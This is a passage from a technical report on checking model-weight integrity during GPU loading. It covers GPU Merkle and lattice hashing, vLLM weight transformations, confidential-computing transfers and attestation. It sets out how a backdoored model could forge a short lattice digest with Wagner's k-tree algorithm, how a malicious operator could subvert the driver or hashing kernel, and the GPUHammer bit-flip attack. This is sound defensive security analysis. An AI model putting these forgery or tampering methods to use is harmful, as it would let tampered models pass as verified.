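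Ordinary SHA-256 digests of whole tensors would be poorly suited to a GPU, because a single thread would have to hash each tensor from start to finish. The fastest published GPU hash rates are several hundred gigabytes per second, but that is the total for more than 20,000 arithmetic units. One unit's share of the lowest of those rates is roughly 16 MB/s, and at that speed the 2.3 GB embedding table in the running example would take more than two minutes.

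The publisher therefore has to supply tree roots as reference values. They don't match the SHA-256 digests that Hugging Face shows, but any processor can compute them. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests from four models of NVIDIA GPU.

### Reaching tensors scattered across GPU memory

PyTorch keeps each tensor in one continuous stretch of GPU memory but puts the tensors wherever there is room. Sentry handles this in three ways.

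The coalesced variant copies all the tensors into one buffer and then hashes the buffer, so it needs room for a second copy of the model. The per-layer variant builds a separate tree for each tensor and then combines the roots. The in-place variant gives the threads a lookup table with the address and size of every tensor. Each thread uses the table to find its own block and reads it from its original location in memory.

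| Model | Parameters | Tensors | Extra memory, coalesced | Per-layer | In-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 60 million | 932 | 270 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| VGG19 | 143 million | 38 | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| GPT2-XL | 1,610 million | 581 | 8,623 MB | 54 MB | 54 MB |

The 8,623 MB for GPT2-XL is more than the 6.4 GB that its parameters should take up. The larger figure is almost exactly the size of 2^20 blocks of 8,192 bytes plus a 32-byte digest for each, so Sentry probably rounds its buffer up to a power of two.

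The coalesced and in-place variants give different roots for the same model because a block in the coalesced buffer can start in one tensor and end in the next, while the in-place variant ends the last block where the tensor ends. The model's signed record therefore has to specify the variant as well as the hash function. The sample records in Gan and Ghodsi's slides specify the Merkle tree and SHA-256 but not the variant.

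The tree algorithms, as written, hash only the tensors' bytes. The root hash for the whole model therefore depends on the order of the tensors but not on their names, shapes or number formats, so an attacker who relabels F16 tensors as BF16 might go undetected. The per-layer record does list each digest under its tensor's name. Loading would be safer if the CPU also checked the file headers, tokenizer and configuration files, which never reach the GPU.

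### What the speed-ups compare

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. They compared it with hashing the same models on the CPU the way Sigstore does, feeding the whole model through one hash function in sequence. The in-place variant was usually the fastest. It was 11 times as fast as the CPU at hashing GPT2 with SHA-256, and 269 times as fast at hashing the larger GPT2-XL with SHA-3.

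Of the three standard functions tested, SHA-256 gained the least from this GPU, with a speedup of at most 30-fold over the CPU. The CPU has special instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA-3 or BLAKE2b, so the GPU's speed was compared with a faster baseline. The GPU may have run SHA-256 and SHA-3 at about the same speed. Hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-3 took the CPU 26 seconds, which the 269-fold GPU speedup reduces to about 0.1 seconds. SHA-256 would take the CPU 3.2 seconds at the 2 GB/s assumed for one core in the running example, and a 30-fold speedup reduces that to about 0.1 seconds as well.

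The comparison overstates the GPU's advantage because part of the gain comes from replacing a sequential hash with a tree, which a CPU can also do. If 30 of the test machine's 64 CPU cores hashed different blocks, they could roughly match the GPU's speed with SHA-256. But hashing on the GPU would leave those cores free and would still work when the weights bypass host memory.

The per-layer variant was mostly slower than the other two because small tensors give the GPU too little to do at once. It did worst on ResNet152, which has less than half the parameters of VGG19 but 932 tensors instead of 38. It would probably also do badly on a model with 50,000 tensors, since Sentry starts a separate queue of GPU work for each tensor.

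Data-centre GPUs have fewer arithmetic units than the A6000 but faster memory. For GPT2-XL with SHA-256, the best of the four GPUs was an A100, at 52 times the CPU's speed.

The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, GPT2-XL, is much smaller than the models in use today. The 554 GB example is more than 80 times its size and needs several GPUs. They also ran GPUDirect Storage in compatibility mode, which passes the data through host memory, so the tests didn't combine GPU hashing with a direct path from the drive. Their design accounts for an attacker who can change the files anywhere before they reach the GPU, including on the user's own disk, but they assume that the machine doing the verification is secure.

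Sentry can also sign a model on the GPU. This takes 9 milliseconds for a single digest and up to 38 for a list of 932. But signing there copies the publisher's private key into GPU memory, where other software with access to that memory could steal it.

### Adding digests instead of building a tree

Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which replaces the tree with a sum. Each thread hashes a block together with its position. The GPU cuts every digest into 16-bit parts and adds up the first parts of all the digests, then the second parts, and so on, dropping any carry:

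L = h(1 ‖ B₁) + h(2 ‖ B₂) + … + h(n ‖ Bₙ)  (each part mod 2^16)

Here is a toy version with three blocks, whose digests have four parts of 4 bits each, so that the sums are modulo 16.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(1 ‖ B₁) | 3 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| h(2 ‖ B₂) | 10 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| h(3 ‖ B₃) | 6 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Sum | 19 | 21 | 34 | 18 |
| Sum mod 16 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

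Suppose the publisher retrains the second block, and its new digest is (4, 11, 0, 13). The publisher subtracts the old digest from the total and adds the new one:

(3, 5, 2, 2) − (10, 5, 12, 1) + (4, 11, 0, 13) = (13, 11, 6, 14)  (mod 16)

The result is the same as adding up all three digests again, and the publisher didn't have to read the other blocks. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes this use for a database, where changing one row means one subtraction and one addition. The digests can also be added in any order, which Sentry uses to check training data that arrives in random order, much as PAL*M does with its multiset hash. For weights, Sentry starts adding up the digests of the small tensors while it is still hashing the large ones, which made the per-layer variant 5 to 41% faster.

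Including the position stops an attacker from rearranging the blocks. Gan and Ghodsi write that Sentry includes each block's index, but their printed per-layer algorithm includes only the tensor's number. Code that followed the printed algorithm would not detect a swap of two blocks within a tensor.

### Why 64 bytes are too few for a lattice digest

Facebook's lattice digests are 2 KB long, or 1,024 parts of 16 bits, while Sentry's are 64 bytes, or 32 parts. A sum is much easier to forge than an ordinary hash because the attacker can adjust many blocks at once. For an ordinary hash, 64 bytes would be more than enough, since finding a collision would take around 2^256 attempts.

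An attacker who has put a backdoor into the weights may try to restore the lattice digest to its published value. They choose k blocks and prepare a list of harmless variants of each, for example by flipping the lowest bits of a few parameters. They then need to pick one variant from each list so that all the digests add up to the right total. This is the generalised birthday problem, which Wagner's k-tree algorithm solves in stages. The algorithm merges the lists in pairs, keeping only the combinations in which some chosen bits of the sum are correct. It then merges the resulting lists in the same way, fixing more bits each time, until one list is left.

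*On Wagner's k-Tree Algorithm Over Integers* (2025) gives the size that each list needs and the running time:

n = m^(1 / (log₂ k + 1)),  time ≈ k × n

Here m is the number of possible totals, which is 2^512 for a 64-byte digest. With k = 2^22 blocks (about four million, or 34 GB of weights), each list needs around 2^22 variants, and the attack takes about 2^44 operations. GPT2-XL has fewer blocks, but an attack using 2^19 of them takes about 2^45 operations.

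That is within reach of an ordinary company or a determined individual. If the variants differ only in the last 128 bytes of a block, each one takes a single step of BLAKE2b, the function that Sentry uses for lattice digests. At the speed given earlier for BLAKE2b, one core could compute 2^44 steps in about 20 days. Merging the lists would take more time, and Wagner's analysis was heuristic, with later proofs of success requiring larger lists. But the attack would have to be trillions of times harder to be infeasible. The threat to this type of hash is well known. *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists LtHash, the design that Facebook and Sentry both use, among the hashes subject to preimage attacks based on the k-tree algorithm.

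Sentry's 64-byte lattice digest therefore shouldn't count as collision resistant. The weakness is worse than an ordinary collision, because the attacker can match a digest that an honest publisher has already signed. A 2 KB digest resists this attack. Even if the attacker uses all 68 million blocks of the 554 GB model, the same formula gives more than 2^600 operations. But the longer digest would be slower to compute. BLAKE2b returns at most 64 bytes, so each block would need at least 32 steps in addition to the 64 for reading the data, and the speeds that Gan and Ghodsi report for lattice hashing, up to 500 times those of their own CPU version, would no longer apply.

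The Merkle variants of Sentry don't have this problem. Gan and Ghodsi's slides also show a combination of a Merkle digest for each layer and a lattice digest for the model. This combination avoids the problem too, as long as the verifier compares every layer's digest and doesn't rely on the sum.

### The Intel Labs framework reads the file twice

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar approach for Intel GPUs. They argue that checking and running the model on the same GPU removes the gap between checking the weights and using them. This holds if the GPU hashes the same copy of the weights that it later computes with.

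Their printed PyTorch loader works differently:

1. It reads the model file into host memory.
2. It passes these bytes to a GPU function, which returns a SHA-384 digest.
3. It opens the file again by name and loads the model into host memory.

The loader never uses the bytes it hashed, so the bytes it does use could differ from them, as with a start-up script that hashes the files first. The model must then be copied from host memory to the GPU, where nothing checks it.

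The printed code also sets its result to "verified" as soon as it has a digest, without comparing the digest with a reference value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies the signers' keys, and otherwise it will load any file.

For models that don't fit in GPU memory, Spoczynski and Melara describe a loop that loads each chunk, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next. The program that later runs the model has to load each chunk again, which leaves the same gap between hashing the weights and using them.

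The paper's performance results section is empty. The paper claims a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but copying a gigabyte to the GPU takes 20 milliseconds at the 50 GB/s of the running example. Its SHA-384 code processes separate inputs in parallel, but not the parts of one input, so it would hash a single large weight file on one slow thread. The paper describes Merkle trees, which would solve this, but includes no code for building one on the GPU.

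Spoczynski and Melara also acknowledge, in their table of capabilities, that hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification will need TDX Connect, a future Intel technology for extending a confidential virtual machine's protection to a GPU. The loader printed in the paper may be only a sketch, and its double read would be easy to fix. But a search turned up no later version of the paper and no published reply, so a diagram is currently the only support for the claim to have removed the gap.

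### Libraries for hashing on GPUs

Much higher speeds than Sentry's seem possible. NVIDIA reports that its cryptography library, cuPQC, hashes data at 388 to 891 GB/s on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server GPU. The figures are for 8 KB messages, the same size as Sentry's blocks. They cover the SHA-2, SHA-3 and SHAKE families, and NVIDIA's text doesn't give the rate for SHA-256 alone. Sentry's rate for GPT2-XL, on an older GPU, works out at 66 to 89 GB/s, depending on whether the padding is counted.

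NVIDIA's comparison is also fairer than most, because it uses 32 threads of a server CPU. The GPU was still 14 to 103 times as fast. The smallest speedup was probably for SHA-256, for the same reason as in Sentry's tests.

Hashing the blocks is most of the work of building a tree, and cuPQC can also do the rest. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* says that version 0.4 can build binary trees and check single blocks against the root. The only published timings for whole trees are for Poseidon 2, a hash function meant for zero-knowledge proofs, so they don't help predict the speed of a SHA-256 tree.

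cuPQC is a set of building blocks, and someone still has to write the software that finds the tensors, hashes them and compares the result with a signed manifest. In 2025, Red Hat described GPU hashing as a possible future addition to the model-signing library. The open-source project meant to provide it is OpenSSF's *gpu-hashlib*, which is at an early stage. In a copy of its page from June 2026, the project had three commits and no releases. The part for Intel GPUs was complete, but the NVIDIA part consisted of placeholders.

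When no suitable GPU code is available, gpu-hashlib falls back to the CPU, which is slower but gives an equally valid result. In OpenSSF's examples, the caller passes in data from host memory and gets a digest back. Hashing this way would speed up signing and checks before loading, but it doesn't check tensors already on the GPU.

### The running example on eight GPUs

Suppose eight 80 GB GPUs each hold an equal share of the 554 GB model, or 69.25 GB. Each GPU has about 8.5 million blocks to hash. The reduction kernel runs three times, reducing the 8.5 million digests to 8,256, then to nine, and then to one.

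Only the in-place variant looks practical here. The coalesced variant would need another 69 GB on a GPU that has less than 11 GB left, and the per-layer variant would have to handle up to 50,000 tensors or slices of tensors. The digests for in-place hashing take up 270 MB per GPU, or nearly 600 MB if memory use grows in proportion to Sentry's 54 MB. The GPU can free this memory after the check.

The table compares loading times at the assumed 10 GB/s and at the 26.4 GB/s that fastsafetensors reached with four drives. The GPUs start hashing only after the whole model has loaded.

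| Method | Storage at 10 GB/s | Storage at 26.4 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.4 s | 21.0 s |
| One CPU core, during the load | 277 s | 277 s |
| Enough CPU cores, during the load | 55.4 s (5 cores in theory) | 21.0 s (14 cores) |
| GPUs at 66 GB/s each (Sentry) | 56.4 s | 22.0 s |
| GPUs at 388 GB/s each (cuPQC, lowest) | 55.6 s | 21.2 s |
| GPUs at 891 GB/s each (cuPQC, highest) | 55.5 s | 21.1 s |

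Even at Sentry's speed, the check adds only about a second. Moving the hashing to the GPUs saves no time on a server with plenty of idle cores, but it frees those cores and lets the server use the direct path from the drives.

Choosing the reference values takes more thought than making the hashing fast. If the loader splits each matrix across eight GPUs, the publisher has no digests for the slices. An operator can load a verified copy once, record each GPU's tree root and check against those roots at every later start, but they are valid only for that split. Alternatively, each GPU can hash complete files or tensors as they arrive and then exchange slices with the others. The publisher's tree roots then work for any number of GPUs, but the check does not cover the exchange.

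The check is quick enough for a server to repeat while the model is running. Spoczynski and Melara show a monitoring command with a 30-second interval. At the lowest cuPQC rate, hashing 69.25 GB takes 0.18 seconds, so a check every 30 seconds would use about 0.6% of the GPU's time. Repeating the check would catch memory errors and stray writes that happen after loading, which no check on the way to the GPU can catch.

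### Who has to be trusted when a GPU checks itself

The GPU runs whatever code the host gives it. On an ordinary machine, a malicious operator could replace the hashing kernel with one that ignores the weights and returns the expected digest, which is public.

The operator could also leave the kernel unchanged and modify the driver, the software through which programs control the GPU. The driver maps addresses to physical memory. A modified driver could direct the hashing kernel to a genuine copy of the weights and the inference kernels to another model, or overwrite the weights after the check finishes.

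Finally, a program has to compare the digest with the reference value and stop the server from starting if they differ. Sentry also verifies the publisher's signature on the GPU, but a program on the CPU still acts on the result. An operator who controls that program can ignore a failed check without interfering with the GPU.

A remote customer can't get around this by sending a random number for the GPU to include in the hash. The random number would stop the operator from replaying an old hash, but an operator with a genuine copy of the weights could compute a new hash whenever a customer asks, while using a different model to handle requests.

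Hashing on the CPU requires much the same trust, since the driver could also change the weights after they pass the check in host memory. Hashing on the GPU adds protection against faults and tampering on the way to the GPU, such as a device on the bus that alters the data, provided the driver and the hashing code are trustworthy. Gan and Ghodsi make this assumption, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine.

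To protect against a malicious operator, the driver, the hashing kernel and the program that compares the digests all have to run from inside a confidential virtual machine whose launch measurement covers them, and the host must not be able to access the GPU. Sentry compiles its kernels from source code when it starts, so the measurement would have to cover both the source and the compiler. The GPU's signed report doesn't include the weights, so a customer learns their digest only from the software in the virtual machine.

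## From verified files to the tensors in GPU memory

A loader can verify every byte of a model's files and still leave bytes in GPU memory that match none of the publisher's digests. Inference servers rearrange the weights as they load them, and some also convert the numbers to a smaller format. A checker therefore has to rely either on the software that makes these changes or on a second set of digests. The weights also have to cross the link to the GPU unchanged and stay unchanged while the server runs.

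### What vLLM does to a tensor

Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, list seven steps between the arrival of a tensor and its final place on one GPU:

1. Fuse: vLLM joins tensors that a layer uses together, such as the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer.
2. Relayout: it transposes or reshapes the data if the model's format requires it.
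3. Split: it selects the parts this GPU needs, such as certain experts, the parallel sub-networks of which each word uses only a few.
4. Shard: it cuts out this GPU's slice if several GPUs share each matrix.
5. Buffer: it collects the pieces of a layer in a temporary buffer.
6. Process: it quantizes the numbers if the operator has asked for that, then pads and reorders them for the GPU program that will use them.
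7. Copy: it writes the result to its final location in GPU memory.

The details vary between models. For Llama 4, vLLM transposes the expert tensor and splits it in two before selecting any experts. Other software makes similar changes. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library merges the separate expert matrices of some models into one large tensor with a new name.

Padding depends on the GPU program. Marlin, which multiplies quantized matrices, works on fixed-size tiles, so vLLM rounds a matrix's dimensions up to multiples of 64 or 128. A slice of 1,000 by 7,168 numbers becomes 1,024 by 7,168, which is 2.4% more data than the file contained.

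### One small matrix on two GPUs

Suppose a layer has a query matrix Q with four rows, (1, 2), (3.5, 7), (3, 5.125) and (9, 14), stored in BF16, and a key matrix K with a single row, (0.5, 1). The server splits Q between two GPUs but gives each a full copy of K, because a single row can't be split. The same problem occurs in real models that have fewer sets of keys than GPUs. This example omits the value matrix for brevity.

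| After this step | GPU 0 | GPU 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Q | 80 3F 00 40 60 40 E0 40 40 40 A4 40 10 41 60 41 | the same 16 bytes |
| Slicing Q | 80 3F 00 40 60 40 E0 40 | 40 40 A4 40 10 41 60 41 |
| Fusing with K | 80 3F 00 40 60 40 E0 40 00 3F 80 3F | 40 40 A4 40 10 41 60 41 00 3F 80 3F |
| Quantizing to FP8 | 68 70 76 7E 60 68 | 6C 72 79 7E 58 60 |
| Transposing and padding | 68 76 60 00 70 7E 68 00 | 6C 79 58 00 72 7E 60 00 |

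The table contains nine different byte strings, so SHA-256 gives nine different digests. Only the digest from the first row matches the publisher's digest of Q.

FP8 is an 8-bit format whose largest value, in the version used here, is 448. To use its full range, the server divides every number by a scale s and stores s separately:

s = (largest absolute value) / 448

GPU 0's largest number is 7, so its scale is 1/64. GPU 1's is 14, so its scale is 1/32. K was the same on both GPUs before this step, but GPU 0 now stores it as 60 68 and GPU 1 as 58 60. If the whole layer were on one GPU, the scale would be 1/32, and the first number in Q would be stored as 60 instead of 68. The bytes therefore depend on the number of GPUs even where the original numbers are identical. Real servers can behave this way too, as in the FP8 example in vLLM's *What is Layerwise (Re)loading?*, which quantizes a layer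 after the server has sliced and fused its weights.

Quantizing also loses information. The number 5.125 becomes 164 after scaling, but the nearest FP8 values are 160 and 176, so the GPU stores 160, which represents 5. A checker that could read GPU memory could recover the publisher's bytes after padding, transposing, fusing and slicing, but not after rounding. Converting to another format changes the digest even when no information is lost, because the same number is stored as different bytes. The number 1, for example, is 80 3F in BF16 and 00 3C in F16.

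### Verifying the file and measuring the loader

The usual way around the mismatch is to check the weights before they are changed and trust the software that changes them. In a confidential virtual machine, dm-verity or a streaming check confirms the bytes from disk, and the launch measurement covers the loader. A customer can then reason that the result on the GPU must be right because the right input went through known code.

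This method needs only the publisher's ordinary digests. The same digests work for any GPU, any number of GPUs and any version of the server, so the method suits public models that thousands of operators run in different ways. It also works for models that the server quantizes while loading, provided the measurement covers the option that turns quantization on.

But the customer has to trust the loader, the inference server, PyTorch, the GPU driver and the GPU programs that quantize and reorder the weights. A bug in any of them could damage the weights after the check without changing the measurement, which identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct.

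The measured software can also include ways to replace the model later. For example, vLLM's reload_weights function loads new weights into a running server. In vLLM's documentation, a small model trained for multiplication answers the prompt "3 4 =" with 12. After the function loads weights trained for addition, the model answers 7. The server never restarts, and the launch measurement stays the same. An operator who relies on a measured loader has to disable this function or make it apply the same checks as the first load.

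### Computing digests for the final layout

The alternative is to load the model once on a trusted machine, hash the contents of each GPU's memory and use those digests as reference values on other machines. This checks the loaded data directly, so it catches loader bugs and corruption on the way to the GPU that a check of the files would miss. Whoever runs the check still has to trust the code that computes the hash.

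The difficulty is the number of reference values. Suppose a publisher wants to support six releases of the server, three types of GPU, and machines with 8 or 16 GPUs. That makes 36 configurations and 432 digests, one for each GPU in each configuration. The digests take up only 14 KB, and 36 loads at 55 seconds each take 33 minutes, but it is expensive to keep every type of machine available and repeat the work for each new release. Letting operators choose between several quantization methods multiplies the number of configurations again.

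For a company with hundreds of identical servers, though, the method takes little extra work. One server produces eight digests, and the others compare their own against these after every start. The company can also save the final layout to disk as a new set of files and check those with ordinary file digests, although the files then work only for that configuration.

A technique from Hao and colleagues could reduce the work. Their software sends new weights from training machines to vLLM servers. It runs vLLM's loading code on an empty tensor, which has a shape but no data and records each operation. The training machine later replays these operations on the real weights to produce the slices each GPU needs. A checker could do the same with verified files and compute digests of the slices for any number of GPUs without owning the GPUs.

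Those digests would apply to the data after step 4, when it is still in BF16 and before any GPU-specific changes. They would cover the transfer but not the quantization that follows. The method also fails for loading code that reads the tensor's values, since the empty tensor has none. Hao and colleagues don't describe any integrity check in their system. For Kimi K2, their system sends 7.9 TB to 128 GPUs in 7.53 seconds, or about 62 GB to each. Hashing each GPU's share on that GPU would take roughly another second at Sentry's speed.

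### Whether two loads give the same bytes

Reference digests for the final layout work only if every correct load produces the same bytes. Slicing, fusing and transposing just copy data, so they meet this condition. Padding meets it only if the software fills the extra space with a fixed value, because otherwise that space may contain bytes left over from earlier use of the memory.

Quantization is less certain to produce the same bytes every time. The largest number in a slice doesn't depend on the order in which the GPU searches, and division and rounding follow fixed rules, so the same version of the code on the same type of GPU should produce the same bytes. Another version might multiply by 1/s instead of dividing by the scale s, which can change the last bit of a result. If that result lies almost exactly between two FP8 values, the stored byte changes too. Methods that choose the scale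 by adding up many numbers are more likely to vary, because the order of addition affects a floating-point sum.

Some software also times several GPU programs at start-up and picks the fastest. If the choice affects how the weights are laid out, two loads on the same machine could differ. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) warns that such choices are unreliable in confidential mode, because NVIDIA restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers there to prevent information leaks.

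vLLM's documentation of layerwise loading doesn't promise identical bytes. An operator who wants to use final-layout digests should load the same model several times, on more than one machine, and compare the results before relying on them.

### Encrypted buffers between the CPU and the GPU

Both methods can fail if the host changes the weights on their way to the GPU. A confidential virtual machine keeps them in private memory, which NVIDIA's H100 can't read directly. NVIDIA's release notes describe a bounce buffer that holds encrypted data between the two. A transfer works as follows:

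1. The driver inside the virtual machine encrypts a piece of data with AES-GCM, using a key that it shares with the GPU.
2. It writes the encrypted data and its authentication tag to memory that both the host and the GPU can access.
3. The GPU reads the data, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected part of its own memory.

The host can alter the buffer, but the tag check will then fail. If the loader has already checked the weights in private memory, the GPU receives the bytes the loader verified.

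Weights pass through shared memory twice on this route, once from the disk and once to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that the two transfers use separate buffers, with the operating system managing one and the GPU driver the other. Unlike the disk's buffer, the GPU's buffer needs no extra hash, because the virtual machine itself sends the data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) has the key to the model. The CPU passes on encrypted weights that it can't read, so it doesn't need a protected environment. But it can't compare the weights with a published digest either, so the accelerator has to do that check.

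Loaders that exchange slices between GPUs also need protection on the direct links. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, encrypts this traffic in confidential mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a gap on the related B300, where the host still runs the software that controls the switches between GPUs, and attestation doesn't cover that software or the routes it sets up.

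### How much the encryption slows loading

The encrypted path is about a fifth as fast as the ordinary one. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s on a B300 and from 55.3 to 10.0 GB/s on an H200, which is from the same generation as the H100. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on a B200. One CPU core does nearly all the encryption for each GPU, and it could encrypt 13.9 GB/s if it did nothing else.

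Adding threads doesn't help. In Asad and Grunseid's test, four threads were as fast as one, and 16 threads cut the speed to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang increased the speed by opening several contexts on the same GPU. A context is a program's session with the GPU, and each one gets its own encrypted channel. On an RTX Pro 6000, the total speed rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to 35 GB/s with 24. The two findings are compatible because Asad and Grunseid ran all their threads in a single context.

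The table applies the rounded speeds to the running example, assuming that eight links are eight times as fast as one.

| Copy to the GPUs | Total speed | Time for 554 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, one GPU at a time | 10 GB/s | 55 s |
| Encrypted, eight GPUs at once | 80 GB/s | 6.9 s |
| Unencrypted, eight GPUs at once | 440 GB/s | 1.3 s |

Reading the files from storage at 10 GB/s takes 55 seconds anyway, so a loader that feeds all eight GPUs at once and overlaps copying with reading shouldn't take noticeably longer in confidential mode. At that rate, encryption for all eight GPUs uses about one CPU core in total, in addition to the five used for hashing.

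Overlapping copying with reading and hashing is harder than usual because, as Yin and Wang found, a program that starts a copy in the background has to wait until the copy finishes. A single-threaded loader would therefore read, hash and copy one step at a time, so it needs separate threads for copying.

Small copies are also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.6 GB/s for copies of 64 MB, but 7.2 GB/s for 1 MB and only 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB. If the loader splits each of 50,000 tensors across eight GPUs, the slices average about 1.4 MB, and copying them one by one would take each GPU nearly ten seconds, compared with seven for large copies. It could take even longer, because Yin and Wang put the fixed overhead at about 330 microseconds per copy, or 16.5 seconds for 50,000 copies. Asad and Grunseid's entire 1 MB copy took only about 140 microseconds. With either figure, the loader should combine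 small tensors into larger transfers.

A poor loader can waste far more time than the encryption takes. In confidential mode, GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with Yin and Wang's loader, which spreads the work over several contexts. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both tests ran in confidential mode, so the ratio compares the two loaders and doesn't measure how much protection slows loading. Creating and closing eight contexts took 9.1 seconds in total, so the 8.4 seconds probably excludes some of that time. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, although the loading time was within 5% on their other machine.

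### Direct access to private memory

Newer hardware is meant to remove the buffer. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the design combines three standards. SPDM authenticates the device and sets up a secure channel, IDE encrypts bus traffic and protects it from changes, and TDISP governs how a virtual machine accepts a device and later gives it up. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. A trusted component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. Once accepted, the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly.

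If the GPU could access private memory directly, the loader would still hash the weights there, but the CPU would no longer have to encrypt them for the GPU. The virtual machine would have to trust the GPU more, though, because the GPU could also write to private memory, and a faulty one could change the weights between the check and the copy.

In 2026 this was still mostly a plan for GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes list the B200 in confidential mode with a bounce buffer, Asad and Grunseid's tests in June used the same arrangement, and Yin and Wang treat TDISP as future work. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced confidential computing across a whole rack of its next GPUs, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured loading over a direct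 path. If a direct path reached the ordinary speed of 55 GB/s, each GPU's share of the example would arrive in 1.3 seconds instead of 6.9, but the complete load would still take 55 seconds because of the storage.

### What a GPU attestation report covers

The GPU's attestation report doesn't include the contents of its memory. A verifier turns the signed report into a list of claims, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives 31 for a single GPU in version 3.0. They cover the certificates, the versions of the driver and the built-in firmware, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, whether the report is fresh, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of the claims refers to model weights or other data that a program has loaded.

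The measurements reflect the state of the hardware. Technicians can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, and NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the measurements and makes attestation fail with older drivers. That failure comes from a change in the memory's configuration, not its contents, so a GPU with working channels still passes attestation when the wrong model is loaded.

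Even the "driver" measurement doesn't cover the kernel driver itself. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer loaded a modified kernel driver and found that attestation still succeeded. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements only of its firmware and hardware settings, including firmware that the driver loads onto it. Since the kernel driver encrypts the weights and controls where they go, the virtual machine's launch measurement has to cover it, directly or through a verified system disk.

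A customer therefore needs two reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU, which have separate verifiers in Intel's description of the process. The first report identifies the loader, the driver and the reference value for the weights. The second shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. The measured software has to connect the two by sending weights only to a GPU that passes the check.

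### Attesting everything that enters the enclave

A launch measurement also can't show whether an attack succeeded later. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine. If the loader has an input-handling bug, the host could send data that exploits it without changing the attestation report.

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, propose measuring every input as well as the initial software. They presented this External-Input Attestation at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Their system keeps a running digest M of everything that enters an enclave, a protected program that other software can't read or modify:

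Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, digest of input i)

On AMD processors, the code that computes M runs at a higher privilege level than the virtual machine's operating system. It copies each input into a page that the host can't access, hashes it there and sets a flag to mark the page as fresh. The enclave reads the input only if the flag is set, then clears both the page and the flag. This prevents the host from changing an input after it is hashed or reusing an old one. A verifier who knows all the inputs repeats the calculation and compares the result.

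The method works because the system adds each input to M before the enclave processes it. An attack has to start with some malicious input, and even if it then takes over the enclave, it can't remove that input from M. The proof assumes that the measuring code is sound and that legitimate inputs don't trigger bugs.

With this method, the verifier can prepare the expected digest in advance because it already knows the model weights. But M, like any running hash, depends on the order of the inputs, so a loader with many parallel reads would have to submit the data in a fixed order. The method also reports a bad input without blocking it, whereas dm-verity stops a bad block before the loader sees it. But this method also covers inputs other than the weights, such as a later command to reload them.

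Huang and colleagues limit their design to inputs that the verifier knows. Customers of a shared service don't know what the others have typed, so they could rarely use the design after loading. A service could publish a single digest for the loading phase, but that digest wouldn't cover attacks through later prompts.

The prototype is also much too slow for large models. It takes 1.51 milliseconds to hash a 4 KB page with SHA-512, or 2.7 MB/s, so the 554 GB model would take about 57 hours. At the speed eBASH measured for SHA-512, one core would need about 4 microseconds per page, which suggests that most of the delay comes from the implementation. Huang and colleagues name faster hashing as the main improvement needed. The low overheads they report, such as 0.47% for training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, come from long computations on small inputs, without GPUs, whereas loading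 weights consists almost entirely of reading input.

### Memory faults and deliberate bit flips

Weights can still change once they are on the GPU. A single flipped bit may barely change a number or may ruin it. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In a 4-bit integer format, a flip in one parameter can't do as much damage, but a flip in a scale shared by many parameters still can.

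Some bit flips come from radiation or worn hardware, and others can be deliberate. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, which is called Rowhammer. In 2025, the GPUHammer attack used this effect on an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim's model, and single bit flips destroyed the accuracy of image classifiers. The attacker never wrote to the weights, so access controls on memory didn't prevent the attack.

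Confidential mode doesn't add a digest that would catch such changes. Yin and Wang explain that NVIDIA protects GPU memory by blocking outside access instead of encrypting each byte. The authentication tag protects the transfer, but the GPU no longer has the tag when it later reads the weights.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. The common type corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two. Three or more can go unnoticed, or the memory can "correct" them to another wrong value. Error correction catches most random faults and makes Rowhammer attacks much harder, so operators should leave it on where the GPU lets them choose. It can't detect a wrong value that software has written, because the memory computes new check bits for whatever it receives.

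### Hashing the weights again while the server runs

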